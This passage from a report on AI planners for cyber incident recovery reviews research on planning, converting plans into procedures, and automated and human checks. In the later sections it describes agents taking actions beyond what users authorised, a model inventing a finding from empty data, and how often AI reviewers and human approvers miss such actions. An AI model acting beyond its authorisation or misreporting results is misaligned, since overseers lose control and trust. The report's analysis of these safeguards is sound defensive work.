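Hammar and his co-authors tested their three planners on recorded attacks from the same four public datasets, which date from 2014 to 2024 and include ransomware, web attacks and multi-stage break-ins. The two papers by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu used 25 incidents. All three papers compared their planner with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

"Recovery time" in these tests is a count of actions, not hours. In the NDSS paper, each action counts as 1, or as 2 if it includes superfluous steps. Yet the paper's own example of a recovery allows one minute for assessing and containing an attack and two hours for copying disks as evidence. In the invented company, the five-hour database restore would count the same as unplugging a cable.

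By this measure the NDSS planner averaged 13.46, against 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.09 for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.28 for o3. The headline improvement of "up to 22%" is over o3, the weakest of the three. The improvement over Gemini was 17%. The planner that can abstain averaged 12.02, an improvement of 30% over o3 and 26% over Gemini. But each time it abstained, it received an explanation of why its preferred action would or wouldn't work. The paper describes no such help for the other models.

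Gao and colleagues report a 23% improvement. They gave a score of 20 to any plan that failed to complete the recovery, and used GPT-5.2 to judge which actions were effective. GPT-5.2 also revised the planner's guesses, so the judge wasn't independent. Comparing alerts improved the results only slightly, perhaps because most test plans had about five actions and left little room for replanning. Producing a plan of that length took 20 minutes on average.

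Fine-tuning accounts for much of the advantage, and some of that may be a matter of style. In the NDSS paper, fine-tuning raised the small model's score for choosing the right kind of action only from 0.93 to 0.97 out of 1, but it raised the share of actions that matched the reference answer from 16% to 89%. The authors conclude that the model mainly learned to write actions in the style of the training examples.

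Stronger models have since replaced all three models in these comparisons. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, August 2026) tested a new planner against four newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the new planner, a conventional planning algorithm decides which server to recover next, a fine-tuned language model writes the commands, and the system tests them in a digital twin. It completed about 90% of recoveries on a network of five servers, compared with less than 75% for the general-purpose models and 50% to 65% for two earlier specialised planners. One of those two used lookahead without a digital twin, as the NDSS planner does, so lookahead alone may no longer give a small model an advantage. The test measured time in seconds but excluded the time spent on planning and on trials in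 the twin.

A larger test the same month included that time. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) used a network of about 33 components and three attacks of increasing difficulty. Its planner guesses what the attacker did, replays that attack in the digital twin and revises the guess if the effects differ from those on the real network. It completed 90%, 88% and 86% of recoveries from the three attacks, while the best general-purpose model for each attack completed 72%, 67% and 60%. Planning took 80 to 107 minutes, which a company facing an 8.5-hour restore could probably accept, especially if it built the empty servers in the meantime.

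Replaying the attack improved the planner's guesses about what the attacker had done. In the easiest scenario, the average share of the attacker's actions that the planner identified rose from 50% to 60%. The planner completed 90% of recoveries in that scenario. It could do so without understanding the whole attack, because a recovery counted as complete when all six markers were set and the commands had worked in the twin. Neither August test included the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

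### Consistent and wrong

A planner given only the last day of logs can make the same mistake as the invented company's team. It can assume the break-in began with Thursday's alert and choose Thursday's infected backup. Restoring that backup loses 26 hours of work, while restoring Tuesday's clean one loses 74, so the wrong plan looks better. None of the safeguards in these papers would reliably catch the mistake.

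| Safeguard | Condition for passing | Result for the plan that restores Thursday's backup |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | The model predicts a short recovery | Passes, because it has as many steps as the correct plan |
| Consistency score | The candidates lead to similar predicted times | Passes if all three assume the same break-in time |
| Alert comparison | The predicted alerts appear | Passes while the intruder stays quiet |
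| Digital twin | The commands work and the services start | Passes unless the test includes a search for what the intruder changed |

In the first two rows, the model checks its own work, so a wrong assumption about the break-in affects both the plan and the predictions. If the planner penalised lost work, lookahead would favour the infected backup.

Tests of general-purpose models suggest that repeated mistakes of this kind are common. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a group only if it answered all four questions correctly four times each.

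A single-try score doesn't show that drop, which is still smaller than it would be if errors were independent. If each of the 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 60% of groups would pass. Far more passed because the failures clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries. Comparing several answers can reveal errors that a model makes only sometimes, but it is much less useful for errors that the model makes every time. Most of the errors in this test involved images, so the percentages don't apply to reading logs, but the clustering also appears in written tests. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), when leading models missed a question on the US law school admission test, they typically chose the same wrong answer five times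 out of five.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is a poor way to detect such errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong. For one small model on science questions, a detector based on disagreement scored 0.88 when the wrong answers varied, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.46 when all the answers were wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement is still a weak sign of correctness overall, but one overconfident model was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where its answers largely agreed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) identifies that model as GPT-4.1, which is now old, but also finds that step-by-step reasoning, which newer models rely on heavily, makes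 errors more consistent.

Asking the same model again is therefore a weak defence against a wrong break-in time. It would be better to have the planner list every plausible time, with the evidence for each and the backup to restore if that time is right. The company's investigators would then see both Tuesday 14:00 and Thursday 09:00, and could look for records that would show which is right.

A second model might also help, though the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that when one model consistently made an error, a model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. In an exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that one model's confident errors often recurred in other companies' models. Even if the two models made different errors, neither would have a record of Tuesday's login if both saw only the last day of logs.

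## Turning the draft into a procedure that software can run

The reference plan for the ransomware case described earlier ends with an instruction to restore the data "from a trusted backup". A person could work with that, but an executor couldn't, because it doesn't specify the system, backup or destination. Before software can run a plan, a person or a program has to turn each sentence into a named action with exact settings and add what the sentence left out, such as how to tell whether the step worked and what to do if it didn't.

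### The database restore, written out

In the invented company, "restore the database from Tuesday's backup" might become this entry:

```
step:     restore-database
action:   restore_backup
settings:
  system:          database
  recovery point:  Tuesday 01:00
  destination:     clean room
after:    restore-identity, reset-admin-passwords
start only if:
  - the identity service accepts a test login
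  - the clean room has no network path to production
  - the recovery point is earlier than the break-in (Tuesday 14:00)
succeeded if:
  - the database starts
  - its consistency check finds no errors
time limit:  7 hours
if it fails:
  - error or time limit: stop and call the database administrator
  - consistency errors: keep the copy as evidence, and ask the
    incident lead whether to restore Monday 01:00 instead
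```

The action, `restore_backup`, comes from the action catalogue and runs a program that somebody has already written and tested. Its settings are typed, so each accepts only a certain kind of value. For example, the recovery point has to be the time of an existing backup, so software can reject "the last good one".

The "after" line lists dependencies. The file server's entry wouldn't list the database, so the executor could restore both at once. The preconditions under "start only if" are separate from these because the identity service might finish restoring and still refuse logins. The time limit allows two hours more than the restore should take, because a much shorter limit could abort a healthy restore and a stuck one could go unnoticed all night if the limit were much longer.

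Writing the failure branches takes the most judgement. Falling back to Monday's backup after a full restore would delay the earliest finish from 8.5 to 13.5 hours and leave the database a day behind the file server. The plan's author could let software make the switch, but in this plan a person decides.

### Conditions that get lost on the way

A language model can do this conversion, but it may drop or change a condition. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contains an example from health insurance. The written specification requires software to extract a patient's body mass index from medical notes and accept it only if it is between 10 and 100. The main program shown as the result has no such check, but it does check a blood-sugar reading, which the specification didn't require. The missing check may be in the extraction step, whose code the paper doesn't print. The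 specification and the program both look sensible, so a reviewer would notice the difference only by comparing them closely.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, try to make such comparisons easier. Their compiler converts a plan in four phases, and a person can review the result of each:

1. Split the text into pieces of data and operations on them.
2. Number the steps and fix their order.
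3. Attach the files, prompts and tools that each step needs.
4. Write the files that the executor loads.

The compiler also translates the formal plan back into plain English, so a database administrator who can't read the notation can still check the plan. Each step receives only the inputs listed for it. Some steps call a model while the plan runs, and the notation marks these separately from steps that only move data.

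Guan and colleagues acknowledge that "compilation validates structure, not intent", so a plan to restore Thursday's infected backup would still compile. They consider the first phase the most fragile. NormCode added numbers of up to 150 digits with 100% accuracy and ran its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps. These tests show that the language can express loops and branches, but they are weak evidence about recovery, where the state of the systems can change during the work. Guan and colleagues didn't compare NormCode with any other system.

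### What belongs in the catalogue

*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) gives a small model, GPT-4o-mini, a catalogue of 25 actions, mostly for processing data, such as reading a spreadsheet, filtering rows and saving a table to a database. Each action has a declared input type and output type. The model writes one plan in JSON, a text format for structured data. Software checks the plan, assembles a program from prewritten code and runs it without calling the model again.

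PlanCompiler completed 278 of 300 tasks (92.67%), and a task counted only if it succeeded in all three runs. GPT-4.1 completed 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62%. Each of these two models wrote a Python program directly from the task description, with no catalogue and no chance to see and fix errors. The test therefore doesn't show how PlanCompiler would compare with an agent that reacts to results as it works.

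Harikumar acknowledges that the tasks also suited the catalogue. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from naming a column, for example, "total" when the test required "count", which PlanCompiler's counting action always uses. If GPT-4.1 had passed all of those tasks, it would have scored about 82%.

PlanCompiler couldn't run the invented company's recovery. Each plan can use an action only once, so a plan could restore one system but not five. The steps also run one after another, so a plan couldn't restore the database and the file server in parallel.

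The model's mistakes are more useful than its score to someone designing a recovery catalogue. In 13 of its 22 failures, the model used an action that accepts any database query as free text instead of the counting action. The queries ran without errors but produced a column with the wrong name. A recovery catalogue that includes "run a script", as the one for Veeam's assistant appears to, has the same weakness on a larger scale.

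Default settings can also produce wrong results without raising an error. An earlier version of PlanCompiler sorted in ascending order whenever a plan didn't specify a direction, so it got some tasks that called for descending order wrong. Harikumar made the direction a required setting. A restore action that used the latest backup by default would be much more dangerous, because a plan that omitted the recovery point would restore Friday's compromised copy.

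If a task needs an action that isn't in the catalogue, PlanCompiler can't build a valid plan that includes it. The model can attach a warning that the action is missing, but the software ignores the warning. A recovery system should instead stop and alert a person.

### How much to leave to the model

Suppose Tuesday's database backup needs an older version of the database software than the clean room's template installs, and the catalogue has no action for installing that version. What happens next depends largely on how much the system leaves to the model.

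| The model's job | Main gain | Main loss | If no action installs the older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the settings of a fixed runbook | People can rehearse the whole procedure | It suits only incidents that its authors expected | The restore fails and a person takes over |
| Choose and order catalogue actions | The plan can fit the incident | A valid plan may still be a bad one | No valid plan works, but the model may submit one anyway |
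| Write code once, for later reuse | It can create new operations | Somebody has to test and review the code | The model can write an installer, but the team must test it mid-recovery |
| Do narrow subtasks inside fixed code | People control the path, and the model reads messy text | People have to write and maintain the code | The program stops and names the step it can't do |

Commvault's Arlie Recover, with its five fixed actions, belongs in the first row, and PlanCompiler belongs in the second.

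Trooskens and colleagues tested the third approach. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write functions of 20 to 50 lines inside prewritten templates. Once the code had passed its tests, ordinary software ran it. The code gave correct results on 96% of 400 tasks that involved picking the right function and filling in its inputs. The tests caught the errors in the other 16 before anyone could use the code. But the last test compares the output with a known right answer, which a team improvising during an attack may not have.

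Writing the code used 9,600 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, while asking the model directly used 552 each time. The code therefore uses fewer tokens in total after about 17 runs. This saving hardly matters for recovery, because a company that rehearsed every month would need nearly a year and a half to reach 17. It matters far more that the team can test the code before an attack.

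Code without a model handles messy text badly. In the same paper, rules written in ordinary code correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as dates and totals, from 5,680 invoices. Code that called the model for each extraction got 80.0%, the same as asking the model directly. For the individual items listed in each invoice, it got 80.4%, compared with 74.5% for the direct approach. Recovery involves a lot of messy text, in logs, tickets and manuals, so calling a model for specific extractions could be useful there too.

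*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around such calls. Experts at the Chinese technology company Alibaba write the procedure as a program, with help from an AI assistant, and the program calls a model only at fixed points. The paper describes two programs used daily to diagnose faults, the closest work to recovery in this group of papers.

One program handles servers whose Java software has run out of memory. It copies the server's memory, compares the copy with the logs and calls the model twice, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a remedy. Copying the memory briefly freezes the server, so a precondition requires that the server has stopped receiving users' traffic. Before the company added this precondition, about six incidents a quarter involved copying memory from a server still in use, and afterwards none did. The average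 time from alert to draft report fell from about 30 minutes to five.

The other program sorts crash reports from an Android app. Its rate of false reports fell from about 30% to 8%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to two rules that stop the program when it can't trace a crash to its source, where a model might otherwise guess. The program has no procedure for one type of crash, so it stops and reports that. These are before-and-after figures from one company, not controlled experiments, and both programs only draft reports for engineers to review, without repairing or restoring anything.

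Success tests mattered as much as preconditions. When Qiu and colleagues removed a check that the memory analysis had found something, the model reported a memory leak even though the data was empty. Similarly, a model asked to summarise a malware scan during a recovery might report a clean result even if the scan never ran.

Writing these programs takes a moderate amount of work. The Java program is 332 lines long. Of 53 workflows that the company tracked, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion between a person and the AI assistant. The rest needed a kind of control that the system lacked, or had business rules that contradicted each other. Finding such contradictions in its recovery rules before an attack could help a company.

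The paper's main benchmark result is weaker evidence. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips within constraints such as budgets, 35.56% of the system's plans met every constraint, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents that used the same model. The paper presents both as results on 1,000 tasks, but three runs of 1,000 tasks can't average 35.56%. That figure does match 64 successes out of 180, and the benchmark's validation set has 180 tasks, so the two systems may have been tested on different tasks. The paper also counts only 11 violations of common-sense rules, although by its own figures about 46% of the plans broke at least one.

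Qiu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, putting all the rules into the other systems' prompts. Their blueprint system still led ATLAS by 37.2 to 24.5, but these scores are hard to interpret, because by the paper's own definition of the score, its main results imply about 71 for the blueprint system and 64 for ATLAS. If the lower scores are correct, they would be good evidence that enforcing a rule in code works better than telling a model about it.

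### Letting the model extend the catalogue

*VADAOrchestra* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for analysts at a central bank. It lets the model fill gaps in the catalogue while the work is under way. The model chooses from a set of tools, each with a declared list of the other tools it depends on. If the model selects the tool that calculates a bank's lending but leaves out the ones that fetch its loans and credit lines, software adds them. In the invented company, the same mechanism could add the three systems that must be restored before the website, but only if somebody had declared those dependencies.

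After each stage, the model reviews the results and can add steps. It can also write new rules for combining data, and a separate logic engine runs those rules. In the paper's example, two companies owe a bank amounts equal to 16.375% and 14.375% of its capital, both below the legal limit of 25%. The system finds that they have the same owner, and the model writes a rule that adds the two debts. The total, 30.75%, exceeds the limit. A fixed procedure that checked each borrower separately would have missed this.

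The benefit depended on the model. On 278 questions about the central bank's data, VADAOrchestra with Llama 3.3 gave exactly the right answer 50% of the time, while Llama using the same tools freely did so 58% of the time. The difference came mainly from rules that had correct syntax but the wrong meaning. With GPT-4o, VADAOrchestra was slightly ahead, at 65% to 63%. In a second test, with some questions requiring up to 1,000 records, VADAOrchestra stayed at 63% or above while free tool use fell to about 55%. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better rules.

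The test involved only reading and combining data, so a wrong rule produced a wrong answer that an analyst could check against the record. In a recovery, a wrong new action could overwrite a disk. Letting a model write new queries during an attack, such as a search for logins from an unfamiliar address, would therefore be much safer than letting it write new actions that change systems. An installer for the older database software would change a system, so the team should test it in the clean room before adding it to the catalogue.

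### Do better models need less structure?

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should never determine control flow, meaning which step runs next, how often it repeats and when the work stops. They consider letting it do so an architectural error that better models can't fix. Their example is a task to fetch eight web pages and summarise each one. A model running the task might fetch one page twice and skip another, but a loop in ordinary code handles each page exactly once.

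The argument depends on how errors compound. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability p, and the decisions are independent, its chance of making n decisions without a mistake is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy, the chance of getting through 50 decisions is about 61%. At 99.9%, it rises to about 95%, but it never reaches 100%, however good the model becomes.

This argument about guarantees is correct, and Qi and colleagues extend it to systems that separate planning from execution, because a model still writes the plan. *Planning in the LLM Era*, by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, makes a related criticism of plans that a model writes in one attempt, and of early systems that added a limited search. It calls these methods unsound, because their plans may not work, and incomplete, because they may fail to find a plan that would work. But a program written by a person isn't guaranteed to contain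 the right plan either. If the programmer forgot to include resetting the administrators' passwords, the program would skip that step every time.

The argument is weaker as a prediction of how often a model will fail. The formula treats every mistake as final, but a model that detects a skipped page can go back and fetch it. Qi and colleagues' own design also gives the model some control, because the program may let it choose the next stage from a limited set of options.

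An experiment by Qi and colleagues offers limited support for using more structure. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, their agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 86.8% of tasks. The same model scored 72.1% without their program, and the best competing system scored 80.4%. The comparison covers only the three parts of the benchmark that the agent was built for, and the competitors' scores come from a public leaderboard. The benchmark's tasks, such as clicking through a browser, also have little in common with restoring a database.

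Other studies support giving capable models less structure. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an agent with deliberately minimal supporting software that fixes about 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote supporting software for weaker ones. The software helped a lot, but less as the weaker model improved, and it could disrupt what the model already did correctly.

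Fixed structure can also prevent a model from solving problems it could otherwise handle. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five coding agents that all used GPT-4o. The best one fixed 147 of 300 bugs, but the five together fixed 184. The paper attributes the difference to the agents' designs. Some of it is probably chance, since five runs of a single agent would also fix more bugs in total than the best of those runs.

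*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most direct test of whether stronger models depend less on structure. Starace predicted before the experiment that they would, but the results contradicted this. The study tried five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on general research tasks in three arrangements: a single agent working step by step; a team of agents that plan, act and rate the results; and a planner followed by an executor. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structure. The models from Google and OpenAI didn't benefit from the team arrangement, so the effect depended more on the model's family than on its strength. The planner followed by an executor also didn't show the advantage Starace had predicted on tasks that involve reading files.

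Sometimes structure affects the cost more than the result. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a fairly small model completed the same software task with every kind of supporting software tested, but doing so cost 139 times as much with the most expensive kind as with the cheapest.

These results are mixed, and they mostly concern average success, which isn't enough when a single mistake is unacceptable. Salesforce found that its earlier agents sometimes returned to steps that a customer had already finished, which is mostly a nuisance. Giving a refund to an impostor is worse, so Salesforce now uses code to check the customer's identity before a refund, much like the balance check in its bank-transfer example. *Harness Engineering* notes that benchmarks don't measure the supporting software that companies need for safety.

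Some mistakes in a recovery are unacceptable, such as deleting the last clean backup or connecting the clean room to production too early. A model that avoided them 99.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making at least one in 50 opportunities. A correctly written check in code would block them every time, as long as every action had to pass through it. As models improve, companies will have good reason to let them choose and order more of the steps, and perhaps draft new actions for testing. Companies should still keep the few checks that prevent irreversible damage, because these add little overhead and a better model would rarely trigger them.

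## Checking and approving the plan before it runs

A company can check a plan at several depths, from reading its text to running all of it on a copy of the systems. The table lists seven checks for the invented company, from weakest to strongest, with one error each would catch and one it would miss.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The database step has no destination | The destination is valid, but it's production instead of the clean room |
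| Permissions | The plan deletes old backups, which the recovery account may not do | The plan resets staff passwords, which the account may do, but not the administrators' |
| Dependency order | The website comes before the application | The application also needs a folder on the file server, and nobody recorded that |
| Preconditions against live state | The clean room has a network path to production | An engineer opens such a path ten minutes after the check |
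| Policy rules | The plan moves traffic before any inspection | The inspection looks only for malware, and the intruder left only a new account |
| Simulation | The restored database would fill the clean room's disks | A payment job that the simulator leaves out pays Wednesday's invoices again |
| Rehearsal in a clean room | The application can't log in to the restored database | The intruder's program stays idle until it can reach the internet |

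The first three checks need only the plan and some stored lists, so they take almost no time. The order check, for example, confirms that everything a step depends on comes before it. The live-state check has to query the systems themselves, and its result can go out of date. Policy rules express a company's own decisions, such as requiring an inspection before traffic moves, and they cover only what the company thought of.

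### Why the checker should be separate from the model

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University made an early case for pairing a language model with outside checkers. They reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They proposed a loop in which the model drafts a plan, critics examine it, and software turns their objections into a new prompt. Hard critics check correctness, including timing and the use of resources. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and may be language models. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan, and any guarantee of correctness comes only from those critics.

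In one test, the hard critic was VAL, a standard program for validating plans. With its feedback, the model's success rate on block-stacking puzzles rose to 82% within 15 rounds, but it reached only about 10% when the same puzzles used misleading names for the blocks and actions. VAL could reject bad plans, but the model still had to come up with a good one.

In another test, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It did worse when it reviewed its own answers than on its first attempt, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which summarises later work, also reports that self-criticism can make plans worse and that improvements come from a sound outside checker. The planner's consistency test described earlier has a similar weakness.

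Models have since become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new planning tasks, many far harder than the earlier puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

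The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, but their plans still need a separate checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the tasks, and nothing in a model's output guarantees that a plan is valid, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL. Other researchers have built stricter checkers, such as VeriPlan (cited in *GNNVerifier*, 2026). It checks a language model's plans using model checking, which systematically explores the states a system can reach.

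Even a sound checker proves only that a plan works in the checker's description of the world. Kambhampati and colleagues compare real planning to NASA's missions, where each reviewer can at best issue a "no objection" certificate. Similarly, when a recovery plan passes its checks, it means only that they found no problem. If the description omits the application's need for a folder on the file server, the validator can pass a plan that doesn't restore that folder.

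Many commercial agents use a second language model as the checker. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents rely mostly on users' approval or a model's review, and largely lack the fixed, rule-based enforcement common in research. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for one such reviewer, which screens the actions of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it with an excuse.

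The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With so few unauthorised actions in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A fixed rule against deleting backups avoids this error because it applies whether or not the user approved the deletion.

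By Anthropic's figures, the reviewer's quick first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Those blocks would constantly interrupt a programmer whose agent takes hundreds of actions a day. This strict setting would suit a recovery plan better, because the plan may have only a few dozen steps, and a needless rejection delays recovery by minutes while a bad restore delays it by hours.

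### Changes that the plan doesn't mention

Restoring Tuesday's database could make the invented company pay some bills twice. If it paid a batch of invoices on Wednesday, the restored records would show them as unpaid, and an automatic payment job could send the money again. The plan contains no payment step, so a validator checking only its text would miss this risk.

Language models are poor at anticipating such effects. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows, all hidden from the models. In one example, an agent assigns an employee two pieces of equipment that both match the employee's security clearance. The first assignment brings the employee's total above three items, which triggers a hidden workflow that lowers the clearance. The employee now holds equipment above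 the permitted level, but the agent sees only messages that its assignments succeeded.

The models attempted 50 tasks averaging 13 steps. Gupta and colleagues counted how often a model reached the goal, and how often it did so without breaking a constraint. They then repeated the test with logs that listed every database change after each action.

| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it without breaking a constraint | The same, with change logs |
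|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

GPT-5.1 succeeded on 11 tasks by the first count and on one by the second, so a company that checked only whether the goal was reached would have missed most of the damage.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably make better use of the logs. But even a better model can't reliably predict the effect of a rule it has never seen. Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of errors to a simpler mistake, in which models confuse a readable name, such as a username, with the code that identifies the record in the database. A format check that looks up each code would catch most of these errors.

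The logs record a change only after it has happened, which is too late to protect a live system. They are much more useful on a test copy, where software can run the plan and compare the logged changes with the intended ones. The comparison needs some filtering, because a single update can produce many logged changes (88 across four tables in one of the paper's examples). An unexpected batch of payments would still be easy to find if someone had written a rule that a restore must not create payments.

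### Simulating the plan, then rehearsing it

A simulation estimates a plan's effects without touching the real system. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, tried this on recorded data from a water-treatment test plant. A forecasting model predicts the water level in a tank over the next 24 time steps. If the predicted peak is above 1,000 mm, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Software rejects any proposal that would add water or exceed the equipment's limits, then adjusts the forecast for each of the others:

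adjusted level at step t = forecast level + rate × min(t + 1, duration)

Steps are numbered from zero, and the drain rate is negative. Draining 40 mm per step for ten steps lowers the forecast by 40 mm in the first step and by 400 mm from the tenth step onwards. The software allows the proposal with the lowest peak, or does nothing if no proposal is better than leaving the tank alone.

In 15 simulated attacks, the system forecast eight breaches of the limit and prevented five. Gopali and colleagues report this as better than the four and two prevented by versions with older forecasting models. But they scored each version against its own forecasts, and one of the older versions prevented all four of the breaches it forecast. The software also rejected 16 of the model's 24 proposals, but this is little evidence about their safety, because the model offered three at a time and the software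 could choose only one.

The study is better evidence that simulation can stop crude errors quickly. The model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, and the software blocked it. A full cycle took about two seconds. The study is weak evidence that the allowed actions would have worked, because the software used the same formula to choose the actions and to calculate their results. If a valve had stuck, the simulated water would still have drained. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out effects such as inflow from other tanks and sensor delays.

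No simple formula describes a company's databases, so simulating a recovery usually means building a digital twin, as some of the planners described earlier do. A rehearsal in a clean room goes further by running the real software on the real backups. In a cyber-recovery the team restores into a clean room anyway, so the 8.5-hour restore is also the rehearsal, and the team doesn't have to do the work twice. Until the team moves traffic to the restored systems, it can discard the result and lose only time. The clean room's isolation also stops the payment job from sending money, but anyone who checked the logs for the attempt would find it.

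### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a planner writes 100 plans for familiar incidents, and 10 are wrong. The checks catch 80% of the wrong plans and also reject 5% of the good ones. In unfamiliar incidents, the planner makes more mistakes and the checks catch a smaller share of them, so suppose 40 out of 100 plans are wrong and the checks catch 30% of those.

| | Familiar incidents | Unfamiliar incidents |
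|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong plans accepted | 2 | 28 |
| Good plans accepted | 85.5 | 57 |
| All plans accepted | 87.5 | 85 |
| Share of accepted plans that are wrong | 2.3% | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the validator's approval can become less reliable. If only the planner got worse, 12% of accepted plans would be wrong, compared with about 8% if only the checks got worse. An unfamiliar incident is likely to make both worse, and then 33% of accepted plans would be wrong.

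The company would get almost no warning, because the acceptance rate falls only from 87.5% in the familiar case to 85% in the unfamiliar one, even though a third of the plans accepted in the unfamiliar case are wrong.

The table also assumes that the planner gets only one attempt. If it can revise rejected plans, as in Kambhampati and colleagues' loop, a wrong plan has more chances to pass. If the checks catch 80% of wrong plans and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five wrong drafts passes is 67%. Retries do no harm when the checks are complete, but otherwise the loop can end up selecting plans whose errors the checks miss. A company should therefore limit the number of attempts and tell the approver how many there were.

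### Do people catch what the checks miss?

Many people trust a plan that looks sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a television repair, each with a plan written by GPT-3.5. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

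Between 3% and 27% of participants, depending on the task and group, correctly distrusted the flawed plans. Overall, participants judged the plans correctly about half the time, roughly what they would have scored by trusting every plan.

Some of that trust was reasonable, because one of the flawed plans, for repaying a credit card, still led to the right result in 78% of runs without human help. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced. That plan put two transactions into one step, the software carried out only one of them, and no run with the original plan succeeded. Yet at least 73% of participants in every group misjudged it.

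Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered their average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5. The edits improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse. Approving individual actions helped more when the mistake was visible. In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the software often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could step in, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

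GPT-3.5 is now very old, and the participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the tasks, whereas a recovery team would know its systems far better. But newer models also write more convincing plans, and hidden faults can mislead people with relevant skills too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with silent defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident, partly because they had run generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. A compromised backup that restores without errors is also a silent defect.

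Having users approve many small requests seems to work even less well. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

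Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. The 5% figure matters more to a company that puts a human approver after its automated checks, because the approver sees only what the checks let through. If approvers caught 5% of the 28 wrong plans accepted in the unfamiliar case and rejected no good ones, the share of accepted plans that were wrong would fall only from 33% to 32%.

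Anthropic was promoting the automated reviewer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so real users might be more careful. Plans also seem to get more attention than single commands, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though they may reject many of those because they want something different, not because they found an error. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include most recoveries.

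### The case against approval prompts

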